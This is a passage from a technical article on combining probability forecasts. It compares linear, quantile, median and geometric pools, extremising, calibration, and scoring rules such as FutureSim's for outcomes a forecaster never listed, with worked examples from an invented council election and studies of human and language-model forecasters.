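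Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the methods on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles did better than averaging probabilities, both when the average of the probabilities was overconfident and when it was underconfident. They explain that the shape of the quantile average can make it the better forecast even in the overconfident case, where its narrowness would seem to make the problem worse.

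Those results concern ordinary economic variables, and a rare extreme that only one person lists is a harder case. Suppose nine forecasters are sure that a small hospital will have 10 flu admissions next week, and a tenth gives 10 a 90% chance and 100 a 10% chance:

| Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 99% on 10, 1% on 100 |
| Average the quantiles | 90% on 10, 10% on 19 |
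| Median of the cumulative probabilities | 100% on 10 |

Both averages have a mean of 10.9, but the quantile average turns a small chance of a crisis into a larger chance of a slightly busy week. Only the other average would help a hospital manager decide whether to open another ward. Quantile averaging can give the highest listed value a positive probability only if every forecaster with positive weight does too, because the highest value possible under the pooled forecast is the weighted average of the highest values possible under the individual forecasts.

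The form in which forecasters submit their predictions can determine which method a program uses. In the hubverse software, *simple_ensemble* by default combines category probabilities into a linear pool but quantile forecasts into a quantile average. A linear pool of quantile forecasts requires *linear_pool*, which estimates a full distribution for each model and, by default, draws 10,000 values from each. Users can also replace the mean with a median, as the documentation's example does for both quantiles and category probabilities. Anyone who copies that example should check that the category probabilities still sum to 1.

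### How Metaculus combines multiple-choice forecasts

Metaculus' *FAQ* describes the site's combined forecast, the Community Prediction, as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site keeps only each person's latest forecast and sets the weights by order of recency. A weighted median is the point with half of the total weight on either side, so a candidate's combined forecast depends on the share of the weight behind him rather than the share of people. This helps when a candidate enters late, because the forecasts that give him a serious chance are likely to be newer. By default, the site also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it.

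A multiple-choice question gives every forecaster the same options. Medians taken separately for each option generally don't sum to 100%, so they need rescaling or a similar adjustment. Metaculus asks for probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so forecasters don't enter exact zeros.

The shared list prevents accidental omissions, but a large minority's forecasts can still have little effect on the median. Suppose 40 of 100 equally weighted forecasters give Davis 50% and the other 60 give him 0.1%. His linear pool is 20%, while his median is 0.1% before any rescaling. If he wins, the log score is 1.6 for the pool and 6.9 for the median.

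Metaculus also has question groups, which put several separate questions on one page. People can skip any of them, and the site combines the answers to each question independently. If the council election were a question group and the three forecasters skipped the candidates they had not listed, the unweighted medians would be Adams 0.5, Baker 0.3, Clark 0.1 and Davis 0.5. These sum to 1.4, the same total as averaging each candidate's probabilities over only the forecasters who listed that candidate, and Davis's 0.5 would again come from one person. Metaculus warns that the probabilities in a group need not sum to 100%, and recommends the multiple-choice format when exactly one option must happen.

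## How are forecasts scored when forecasters write their own lists of outcomes?

Both the Brier score and the log score need a probability for the outcome that happened, and forecasters who write their own lists may not have given one. In *The “Other” Option*, a forecaster recalls predicting which NBA player would average the most points per game in one week of October. The forecaster named five stars, including LeBron James and Steph Curry, and put 23% on "other". The top scorer was Ja Morant, who was not one of the five.

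Suppose the five stars shared the remaining 77% equally, at 15.4% each. If "other" counts as the right answer, the Brier score is 0.77² + 5 × 0.154² = 0.71. If Morant instead counts as an outcome with probability 0, and the 23% counts as unassigned, the score is 1 + 5 × 0.154² = 1.12.

Counting "other" as right seems fairer because the forecaster allowed for a name missing from the list, but it lets someone get a perfect score on every question by naming nobody and giving "other" 100%. This trick fails when everyone uses the same list, because "other" is then wrong whenever a listed outcome happens.

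Treating an unlisted winner as if the forecaster had given it 0% also defeats the trick, and it still gives some credit for caution. The forecaster decided afterwards that "other" should have had 60–70%. Leaving 65% unassigned and putting 7% on each star would have improved the score from 1.12 to 1.02.

### The FutureSim score

FutureSim, the news-forecasting test in which language models list up to five possible answers, counts a missing winner as 0. Goel and colleagues define the score for a question as

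1 − the sum of (p(x) − result)², over every listed outcome and the true one,

where the result is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for the others. This is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 1, one who gives no forecast scores 0, and one who puts everything on a single wrong answer scores −1.

Their worked example asks which team will win the 2026 Super Bowl. A forecaster gives the Seattle Seahawks 0.55, the Chiefs 0.25 and the 49ers 0.10, leaving 0.10 unassigned. The Seahawks won, so the score is

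1 − 0.45² − 0.25² − 0.10² = 0.725.

A second forecaster gives the Chiefs 0.55, the Bills 0.20, the Seahawks 0.15 and the 49ers 0.10, and scores −0.075. This list also includes the winner, but the forecaster would have scored higher by submitting no forecast.

Multiplying out the squares simplifies the formula to twice the probability of the true outcome minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. For both Super Bowl forecasts the squares sum to 0.375, so the scores are 1.10 − 0.375 = 0.725 and 0.30 − 0.375 = −0.075. If a team on neither list had won, both forecasters would have scored −0.375.

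Goel and colleagues also publish a real forecast that OpenAI's GPT 5.5 submitted of who would become Nepal's prime minister. It gave Balendra Shah the highest probability, 0.34, and four other politicians 0.18, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05, for a total of 0.77. Shah took office, so this forecast would score 0.68 − 0.171 = 0.509. If someone not on the list had won, it would have scored −0.171.

### Why the probabilities need not sum to 1

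A score is proper if forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Goel and colleagues prove that their score is proper even when the stated probabilities sum to less than 1.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an outcome has probability b, and states p. This entry adds 2p to her score if the outcome happens and subtracts p² whatever happens, so on average it contributes

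2bp − p² = b² − (p − b)².

This is largest when p = b, and the other entries do not affect it. She can therefore set each probability separately and leave the remainder unassigned. If GPT 5.5's five numbers were its honest beliefs, scaling them up to sum to 1 would lower its expected score by about 0.015.

The instructions forbid "Other" because, under the same formula, listing it can only lower the score. The program that checks the answers never accepts "Other" as correct, so b is 0 and the entry contributes −p². Writing "Other: 0.23" instead of leaving 0.23 unassigned would lower GPT 5.5's score by about 0.053 whoever won.

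The proof assumes that a list's entries are distinct and that each matches at most one possible answer. In practice another language model, DeepSeek V3.2, checks whether an entry matches the true answer, with instructions to reject any entry that is vaguer than that answer. In the council election, Forecaster 4 gave "a Conservative" 0.8 and Davis 0.2. If Adams won, he would get a harsh score of −0.68 despite being right about the party, because the question was who would win and he did not name her.

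### Results from FutureSim

Goel and colleagues generated 330 questions from Al Jazeera articles, whose answers became known between 1 January and 28 March 2026. The models worked through this period one simulated day at a time. They could search only news published up to that day, and could revise any forecast until its question closed. The researchers removed questions that models could already answer confidently from news before mid-2025. They also removed questions that models still got wrong with full web access in April 2026, because the answer key might be wrong. This second filter may also have removed some hard questions whose answer key was correct.

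GPT 5.5 did best, and the answer it rated most likely was right on about 25% of the questions. When run in their recommended software, the three models with publicly available weights (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus) scored below 0 on average, which is worse than making no forecasts.

Forecasters can easily score below 0 on questions this hard. Suppose a forecaster gives one answer per question, always with the same probability p, and is right a quarter of the time. Her average score is 0.5p − p², which is negative when p exceeds 0.5. Even with a perfectly calibrated p of 0.25, she scores only 0.0625. Overconfidence was common in the test. GPT 5.5 had assigned its final top answer a probability of at least 0.5 in 27.4% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

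When the researchers asked GPT 5.5 each question afresh one day before the answer became known, its accuracy rose from 24.8% to 31.2%, but its score did not improve significantly. They attribute this to how the model divided probability among the possible answers.

These results describe models from early 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by that summer, ten professional forecasters on Metaculus had no statistically significant lead over a team of the ten best AI forecasters.

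From the second day on, the three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 in Goel and colleagues' pooling experiment could see the previous day's zero-filled pool. This resembles sending every forecaster the combined list of outcomes and asking again, except that the copies could also see the probabilities.

The copies' forecasts moved towards the pool over time, even though the instructions said that each copy had to be more accurate than the group to earn a positive score. The forecasts of copies running separately drifted apart. The researchers report the scores of the individual copies but not of the pool, so the experiment doesn't show whether zero filling produced good forecasts.

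### Scoring a single best guess

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, which several of the same researchers published in December 2025, uses a simpler score. The forecaster gives one answer and its probability q, and scores

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if it is wrong.

This is the FutureSim score for a list with one name. Forecaster 1, who gave Adams 0.6, Baker 0.3 and Clark 0.1, would submit only "Adams, 0.6". She would score 0.84 if Adams won and −0.36 if anyone else did, so she would get the same score for a win by Baker as for a win by Davis, who wasn't on her original list. With her full list, she would score 0.74 if Adams won, 0.14 if Baker won and −0.46 if Davis won.

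The score assumes that the forecaster gives every other answer a probability of 0. The researchers admit in a footnote that this is "technically incorrect", because she may think other answers are possible. They add that she should ideally report every answer she gives some probability, but leave this for future work. FutureSim mostly meets this ideal by allowing five answers.

Forecasters still do best by reporting their honest probability for the one answer the score covers. An honest guess with probability b scores b² on average, so the best choice is the most likely answer. But b² is tiny when b is small, and an honest guess with a 5% chance of being right scores only 0.0025 on average. As a result, a model trained with this score learned to answer "Unknown", with a probability near 0, in about 40% of its responses.

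The researchers then added one point for every correct answer. The same 5% guess was now worth 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of responses. The extra point does not depend on q, so the model still had no reason to misstate its confidence.

### What it costs to leave an outcome out

If an honest entry with probability b adds b² to the expected score, omitting it costs b². The cost is larger if the forecaster moves the omitted probability to a name on her list, since that entry is then wrong by b as well:

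| Probability of the omitted outcome | Expected cost if left unassigned | Expected cost if moved to one listed name |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Omitting many unlikely outcomes worsens the expected Brier score much less than omitting one outcome with the same total probability. Omitting one candidate with a 20% chance adds a penalty of 0.04, while omitting 20 candidates with a 1% chance each adds 0.002 in total, although in both cases the winner will be missing from the list one time in five. The basketball question resembled the second case, since dozens of players each had a small chance. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's lists are complete, and a forecaster who wants a good score has little reason to list unlikely outcomes. The resulting zeros matter more to anyone who later pools her forecast by a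 rule such as the geometric mean.

Unlikely outcomes matter much more with the log score. A forecaster who keeps omitting outcomes that have a 2% chance will eventually omit one that happens, and her average score will then be infinite.

Scorers usually limit the penalty for omitting an outcome by setting a minimum probability, or floor. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on questions from Polymarket. Each question has a fixed list of options, but a model can still leave one out or misspell it. For the Brier score, a missing option counts as 0, as in FutureSim. For the log score, *Forecast-Dojo* raises any probability below 0.001 to 0.001, so the penalty is 6.9 if an omitted option wins. With this floor, omitting a 2% outcome and spreading its probability proportionally over the others increases the penalty by about 0.04 on average.

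A floor works less well when people write their own lists. The penalty for an unlisted winner is then 6.9 no matter how much probability the forecaster left unassigned. If GPT 5.5 had scaled up its Nepal forecast to sum to 1, its log score would have improved by 0.26 if one of the five won and stayed the same otherwise. The log score with a floor therefore gives forecasters a reason to hide their doubts about the list, while the FutureSim score does not. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling every forecast to sum to 1, which is reasonable when the list contains every possible answer.

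When a question has a fixed list of K options and there is no usable forecast, Ye and colleagues give each option a probability of 1/K, for a Brier score of 1 − 1/K. This default can be generous. Without research tools, the model gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.896, worse than the 0.771 that equal probabilities would have averaged. Equal probabilities can't be assigned in an open question because K is unknown. FutureSim gives abstaining a score of 0, which corresponds to a Brier score of 1, so a weak forecaster has less to gain from abstaining than under the 1/K rule.

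### How pooling limits the loss

A linear pool protects against infinite log scores as long as someone lists the winner. The pool adds up non-negative contributions, so the probability it gives to outcome x is at least the contribution of any one forecaster:

pool(x) ≥ wᵢpᵢ(x).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

log score of the pool ≤ log score of forecaster i + ln(1/wᵢ).

If n forecasters have equal weights, the last term is ln n. The pool's score is then worse than the best forecaster's by at most 1.10 with three forecasters, 2.30 with ten and 4.61 with a hundred.

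If Davis wins the council election, the pool has the largest loss that this limit allows. Forecaster 3 gave him 0.5 and scores 0.69. The other two gave him no probability, so the pool scores 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79. If they had given him any probability, the pool's score would have been closer to Forecaster 3's. The geometric pool has no such limit, because if one forecaster gives zero to the outcome that occurs, its score is infinite however well the others did.

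The limit applies to each question, so over 100 questions the pool of three could fall behind the best forecaster by up to 110. Updating the weights after each question reduces this limit to 1.10 for all 100 questions together. To update them, you multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability she gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. The pool's probability for the whole series of results is then the average of the three forecasters' probabilities for it, which is at least a third of the highest.

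Unlisted outcomes cause problems for this method too. If a forecaster omits an outcome that then occurs, her weight is multiplied by 0, and no later success can restore it. If every forecaster does this at some point, all their totals are infinite and the guarantee is worthless. Setting a small minimum probability for every outcome in each individual forecast would prevent this, even though such a minimum hardly changes a linear pool on a single question.

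### Scores for the council election

The table gives the scores of four pooling rules on the original election forecasts, where only Forecaster 3 listed Davis. Lower is better:

| | Brier score if Davis wins | Brier score if Adams wins | Log score if Davis wins | Log score if Adams wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over listers, rescaled | 0.583 | 0.678 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Linear pool with zero filling | 1.018 | 0.484 | 1.79 | 0.84 |
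| Geometric pool | 1.501 | 0.453 | infinite | 0.65 |
| Median, rescaled | 1.531 | 0.281 | infinite | 0.47 |

Averaging over the listers has the best Brier score and the median the worst if Davis wins, and the whole order reverses if Adams wins. Averaging over the listers gave Davis 36%, the linear pool gave him 17%, and the other two rules gave him 0% and Adams more. Scores from a single election therefore mostly reflect which rule happened to favour the winner.

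The rule with the best expected Brier score depends on each candidate's true chance of winning. Suppose Clark cannot win, and Adams and Baker are equally likely to win if Davis loses. The geometric pool is then best if Davis's chance is below about 9%, the linear pool if it is between about 9% and 29%, and the average over listers if it is higher. If Baker cannot win either, the linear pool is best only if Davis's chance is between about 28% and 31%, and the median is best below that range.

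Counting how often each rule scores better would be misleading. If Davis has a 20% chance and Adams and Baker have 40% each, the geometric pool has a better Brier score than the linear pool in four elections out of five. But its average score is worse, at 0.701 compared with 0.644, because it scores much worse when Davis wins. The gap between the two rules' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.21 across elections, so it would take nearly 60 independent elections like this one for the average gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

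## Is the average more accurate than its members, and is it calibrated?

The linear pool's Brier score is always at least as good as the average score of its members (the forecasters who contribute to it). This holds whatever happens, so it requires no data to establish, whereas telling two pooling rules apart takes many elections. But if every member is calibrated, the pool is not calibrated unless the members always agree.

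### Why the pool beats the average member

Take one outcome. Let r be its result (1 if it happened and 0 if not), pᵢ the probability from forecaster i, and p the pooled probability. Since pᵢ − r is the sum of pᵢ − p and p − r,

(pᵢ − r)² = (p − r)² + (pᵢ − p)² + 2(p − r)(pᵢ − p).

Now take the weighted average over the forecasters. The last term disappears, because the gaps pᵢ − p average to zero. Adding up the outcomes then gives

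pool's Brier score = members' average Brier score − D,

where D is the average squared distance between the members' forecasts and the pool.

If Davis wins the council election, the three forecasters score 1.46, 1.50 and 0.38, an average of 1.113. Subtracting D (0.096) gives the pool's score of 1.018, apart from rounding. D depends only on the forecasts, so the pool has the same advantage whoever wins.

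*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from language models, gives a simpler illustration. A forecast of 50% is better than tossing a coin to choose between 0% and 100%, whatever the outcome. Its Brier score is 0.5, while the coin toss averages 1.

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, extends the result to a large family of scores. Given a measure of distance between outcomes, a kernel score is the average distance from a random draw of the forecast to the actual outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. The Brier score is the case where any two different outcomes are 2 apart. Other kernel scores apply to whole distributions for quantities such as inflation or exchange rates. Under every kernel score, the pool beats the average of its members' scores by an amount D that doesn't depend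 on the outcome.

The log score is not a kernel score, but the pool still beats the average member. The curve −ln p is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on it never passes below the curve. Jensen's inequality says that the value of a convex curve at an average is at most the average of its values:

−ln(w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) ≤ −(w₁ ln p₁ + … + wₙ ln pₙ).

The left side is the pool's log score, and the right side is the average of the members' log scores. If Adams wins, the pool scores 0.84 and the members average 0.94. If Baker wins, the pool scores 1.00 and the members average 1.03. The pool's advantage now depends on who wins, because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the probabilities the members gave the winner.

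### Losing to the best member

A pool that beats its average member can still do worse than its best member. In the council election, at least one forecaster beats the pool on the Brier score whoever wins: Forecaster 1 if Adams or Clark wins, Forecaster 2 if Baker wins, and Forecaster 3 if Davis wins. The pool beats the best member only when that member's lead over the average member is smaller than D.

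The pool is more likely to beat all its members over several questions, because different people do well on different ones. Suppose Anna gives the correct answers to two yes-or-no questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and Ben gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Each has an average Brier score of 0.5. The pool gives both correct answers 0.6, so its average score is 0.32.

A combined forecast can be less accurate than the best forecaster alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which 20 language models and a group of people judged new ventures. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on its own than all the models combined, all the people combined or everyone together. The researchers combined rankings and standardised scores instead of averaging probabilities, but the same problem applies to averaging, because weak members can add more error than their disagreement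 removes. Using only the best member requires knowing beforehand which one it is.

The formula also makes disagreement look more valuable than it is. Suppose a fourth forecaster, certain that Clark will win, is added to the election example. D rises from 0.096 to 0.313, but if Adams wins, the pool's score worsens from 0.484 to 0.623, because the members' average score rises by more than D does. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not merely spread-out estimates.

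Zero filling can add this kind of disagreement. Davis's column accounts for 58% of D in the original election, and two of its three numbers are zeros filled in for forecasters who didn't list him. If those two forecasters forgot him, the zeros increase the pool's advantage over its members partly by making the members look worse.

Using the same formula, Krüger finds that equal weights are best if all members are equally accurate on average and every pair of forecasts is, on average, equally far apart. In the election, Forecasters 1 and 2 nearly agree, while Forecaster 3 is far from both. If the three were equally accurate over many elections and always differed this much, the best weights would be about 0.42, 0.09 and 0.49. These weights would raise D only from 0.096 to 0.105, so equal weights lose little here.

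### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it. A forecaster who sees heads should put the probability that the coin is two-headed at 2/3, and one who sees tails should put it at 0.

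Suppose this happens 800 times and the forecasters see different flips. On average, the results are:

| Flips | Draws | Two-headed | Pool | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 500 | 400 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| One heads, one tails | 200 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Both tails | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each forecaster is calibrated. Each gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed on 600 draws, and it is two-headed on 400 of them. But the pool is not calibrated, because its forecasts of 0.67 are too low and its forecasts of 0.33 are too high.

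Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that this always happens with yes-or-no events. If calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree, no weighted average that gives weight to more than one of them is calibrated. The algebra behind D also gives a short proof. When a calibrated forecaster says 0.7, the result r averages 0.7, so r × 0.7 averages 0.49, which is 0.7². Over all her questions, therefore,

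average of r × pᵢ = average of pᵢ².

Take the weighted average of both sides over the forecasters. The left side becomes the average of r × p. The right side is the average of p² plus the average of (pᵢ − p)², since the squares of different numbers average more than the square of their average. So

average of r × p = average of p² + average spread.

The pool could be calibrated only if the spread were zero, which would mean the forecasters never disagreed. For the coins, the three averages are 0.333, 0.306 and 0.028.

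The extra term also shows that the pool is too cautious. Its probabilities are right on average over all questions (they average 0.5 for the coins, and half of the coins are two-headed). But when the pool is above the base rate, the event tends to happen more often than the pool implies, and when it is below the base rate, the event tends to happen less often.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, prove a similar result for forecasts of numbers such as temperatures. If the members are calibrated and sometimes disagree, the pool's distribution is too wide. Changing the weights doesn't help if every forecast is centred on the right value but too wide, because every weighted average of them is then too wide as well. But many real forecasts are too narrow, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools have done well in practice.

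Krüger measures the excess caution using a forecast's implied score, which is the average score it would get if its probabilities were right. In the council election, the members' implied Brier scores average 0.553, and the pool's is 0.649, which is higher by D. But the pool's actual score is lower, and so better, than the members' average by D. If the members' actual scores match their implied scores over many such elections, the pool will average 0.458, which is 2D below its implied score.

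### What any average leaves out

Switching to another kind of average does not solve the problem. Satopää gives an example much like Christensen's drug-dose case. One well-calibrated doctor sees only a patient's MRI scan, another sees only a blood test, and each gives a probability of 0.9 that the patient is healthy. Together the two results justify a probability above 0.9, but the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of the odds all give 0.9.

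The reason is easiest to see with numbers that add up. Suppose two analysts share news that adds £2 million to a sales forecast. The first also has private news that adds £3 million, and the second has private news that adds £1 million. They report increases of £5 million and £3 million, which average £4 million, but all the news together justifies £6 million. Averaging keeps the full effect of the shared news but halves the effect of each piece of private news.

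Averaging works best when people have much the same information. Satopää's example is a 1906 country fair where 787 people guessed an ox's weight by looking at it. Their mean guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging of geopolitical forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

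Satopää proves that a rule cannot use all the information in calibrated forecasts if its result always lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when people disagree. His proof assumes that each forecaster's information is finite. The word "strictly" matters because the right answer can equal the lowest or highest forecast. Suppose two people forecast the probability that a die shows an even number. One learns only whether it shows 1, and the other learns only whether it shows 6. If it shows 1, the first says 0 and the second says 2/5. The right answer is 0, the lowest forecast, because the first person knows that the die shows 1.

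### Transforming the pool

One remedy is to average first and then push the result outwards. The beta-transformed linear pool of Ranjan and Gneiting passes the pooled probability through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters. If both parameters are 1, nothing changes. If both are 2, the new probability is

3p² − 2p³,

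which turns 0.67 into 0.74 and 0.33 into 0.26. Both are closer to the coins' actual frequencies of 0.80 and 0. Gneiting and Ranjan show that the method can correct pools that are too narrow as well as too wide, but it needs past forecasts and results to set the parameters.

Another adjustment for numerical forecasts is to narrow each member's distribution around its median before averaging. In a weather study, estimates of the right scaling factor ranged from 0.65 to 1.03. If the two hospital-admissions forecasts are bell curves, a factor of 0.65 reduces the pool's standard deviation from 12.7 to 11.2. It cannot fall below 10, because the adjustment does not change the gap between the two centres. Exterior trimming, which drops the forecasters with the most extreme means, reduces that gap instead.

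Extremising means pushing a pooled forecast away from even odds. A common formula for a yes-or-no question is

new p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.94.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) starts with random error. Suppose the best available probability is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and half the forecasters report odds nine times too high while half report odds nine times too low. Their forecasts are then 0.988 and 0.5, which average 0.744. Forecasts near the top of the scale have more room to err downwards than upwards, so random errors pull the mean towards 0.5. These errors don't affect the median in the same way, provided errors in both directions are equally common.

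Their second reason is that sensible forecasters give less extreme probabilities when they know they are missing information. Each may be right to say 0.6 on her own evidence, although the group's combined evidence would justify a much higher probability. This affects the median as well as the mean.

If both reasons are correct, the mean should need more extremising than the median, and forecasts from less expert people should need more than forecasts from experts. Baron and colleagues found both patterns on 80 two-option questions about world events. For people who rated themselves as more expert, the best value of a was 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median. For the others, the values were 3.08 and 2.34.

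In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) first average the forecasters' log-odds and then multiply the average by a factor *a*. They use data from over 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. For a yes-or-no question, this method gives the geometric pool when *a* = 1 and the product of the forecasters' odds when *a* equals the number of forecasters.

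Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, so a single forecast of 0 still forces the logit model's combined forecast to 0. Extremising the arithmetic mean avoids this problem, but Baron and colleagues' theory also assumes that nobody forecasts exactly 0 or 1.

### Shared information and overconfidence

How much to extremise depends on how the forecasters' information overlaps, which may not be clear from their forecasts alone. When both forecasters in the coin example say 2/3, the right combined probability is 4/5 if they saw different flips and 2/3 if they saw the same flip.

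Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give a model that covers the cases in between. Suppose two analysts forecast whether the next borrower will default, and both start by treating every default rate as equally likely. Each has seen two loans, both of which defaulted, so each reports 3/4. The right combined probability is 5/6 if they saw four different loans, 4/5 if they had one loan in common, and 3/4 if they saw the same two. They also find that shared information can make the right combined probability closer to the base rate than the average is.

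Real forecasters often share a lot. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that different language models make correlated errors, especially the more capable ones. It also cites Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, which gives a measure of how many independent forecasters a group is worth. If each pair of n forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, the number is

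n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand provide as much as just under 2. Adding more forecasters therefore gives little reason to extremise further.

A pool of overconfident members also needs less extremising. Baron and colleagues found cases where the best a was below 1, which pulls the pool towards 0.5, presumably because people's judgments were much too extreme. In Krüger's formula, the pool's excess caution is 2D minus the members' average overconfidence, measured as the gap between their actual and implied Brier scores, so it is zero when that overconfidence equals 2D. If the members' Brier scores in the council election averaged 0.744 instead of the 0.553 their forecasts imply, the pool's score would average 0.649, the same as its forecast implies.

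Forecasters who leave out possible outcomes are overconfident if their probabilities still sum to 1. If a forecaster's list omits the winner in one election out of ten, she will score worse than she would expect from her own probabilities. The linear pool offsets some of this error by making the forecast less extreme, and extremising would undo that correction.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the objection that extremising requires somebody to choose a. A value that worked for one set of questions may be wrong for the next, and the coin example gives good reason to expect this.

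### Extremising an unlisted outcome

With more than two outcomes, the usual method is to raise every pooled probability to the power a and rescale. On the council election, this gives:

| | Adams | Baker | Clark | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.433 | 0.367 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| Extremised, a = 2 | 0.535 | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.079 |
| Extremised, a = 3 | 0.601 | 0.364 | 0.0003 | 0.034 |
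| Geometric pool | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0 | 0 |

Squaring the pool cuts Davis's probability from 16.7% to 7.9%. It also squares the share of forecasters who list an outcome, so the factor of 1/3 for Davis becomes 1/9 before rescaling. His probability never reaches 0, but it moves towards the veto that averaging avoids. If he wins, the pool's log score is 2.54 with a = 2 and 3.38 with a = 3, compared with 1.79 for the plain average.

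The extremised probability also depends on how the outcomes are grouped. If you ask only whether Davis will win, squaring and renormalising turns 0.167 into 0.038, about half of what he gets on the full list. Extremising therefore loses the marginalisation property that made it safe to merge outcomes in a linear pool.

It may even push Davis in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl and colleagues measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate. In Phoenix it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to even odds. If forecasts from several people with separate evidence average 30%, the adjustment should raise that figure. Satopää and Ungar (2015) likewise push an average away from the long-run mean.

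Squaring and rescaling assumes that all four candidates start out equally likely. Suppose past elections instead suggest base rates of 0.45 each for Adams and Baker, and 0.05 each for Clark and Davis. Dividing each squared probability by the candidate's base rate before rescaling avoids counting the base rates twice. Davis then gets 43%, because the pooled probability of 0.167, though below the 0.25 expected with four equally likely candidates, is well above Davis's base rate of 0.05.

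Neither 7.9% nor 43% is convincing if Forecasters 1 and 2 never thought of Davis. Extremising assumes that the pool understates what several people have learned, and these two have learned nothing about him. All three forecasters considered Adams and Baker, so one could extremise only the split between those two. With a = 2, their combined 0.8 divides into 0.466 for Adams and 0.334 for Baker, and Davis stays at 0.167.

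## Which pooling rule has done best on real forecasts?

No pooling rule has consistently done best. When the forecasts are reasonably good, the mean, the median and the geometric pool score about the same. Correcting the pool for over- or underconfidence has often mattered more than the choice among these rules.

Nearly all the tests use yes-or-no questions, for which averaging log-odds gives the geometric pool. Most researchers score only the probability of "yes". This halves the Brier score, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 instead of 0.5.

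### Human forecasters

In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a forecasting tournament with 100 to 150 questions a year. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, chose a group of "superforecasters" based on their first-year results. In the second year, 17 to 34 of them forecast each event. Satopää and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.128 for the average of their log-odds. Someone who gave the events' overall frequency as the forecast every time would have scored 0.152.

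Poor calibration worsened the pool's score by 0.025, so a perfect correction would have improved the score to about 0.10. Extremising is meant to make this correction, and it helped when Baron and colleagues tried it on data from the same project.

The superforecasters' score also depends on how the researchers handled zeros. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains that they changed every 0 to 0.001 and every 1 to 0.999 to avoid infinite log-odds. If 23 people give an event 0.8 and one gives it 0, this change makes the geometric pool 0.74 instead of 0. The linear pool is 0.77 either way.

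### Ten forecasts from one system

*AIA Forecaster* has the most direct comparison of simple averages. Its language-model system searches the news and forecasts each question ten times. The researchers combined the ten forecasts in different ways on questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated test that draws on prediction markets and public data:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One of the ten forecasts, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
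| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Geometric pool, extremised | 0.1085 |
| Mean, extremised | 0.1076 |

Averaging improved the score by about 0.004, but the three plain averages differed by at most 0.0004, which is too little to choose between them. When the researchers picked single forecasts at random for another comparison on the same benchmark, the score was 0.1199 instead of 0.1182, a difference about four times the largest gap between the averages.

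Extremising the mean improved the score by another 0.0064, more than averaging had. The researchers multiplied the log-odds by √3 (about 1.73), a value Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. A correction fitted to a different set of questions helped less, with a score of 0.1104. The researchers attribute the gain to the models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 0.6 when 0.85 would be right.

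They also tried replacing the average with another language model that reads all ten forecasts. Without search, it scored 0.1168, worse than the mean. When it could search for facts to settle disagreements, it scored 0.1125. This advantage may not carry over to other systems. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the method did worse than the mean in preliminary runs.

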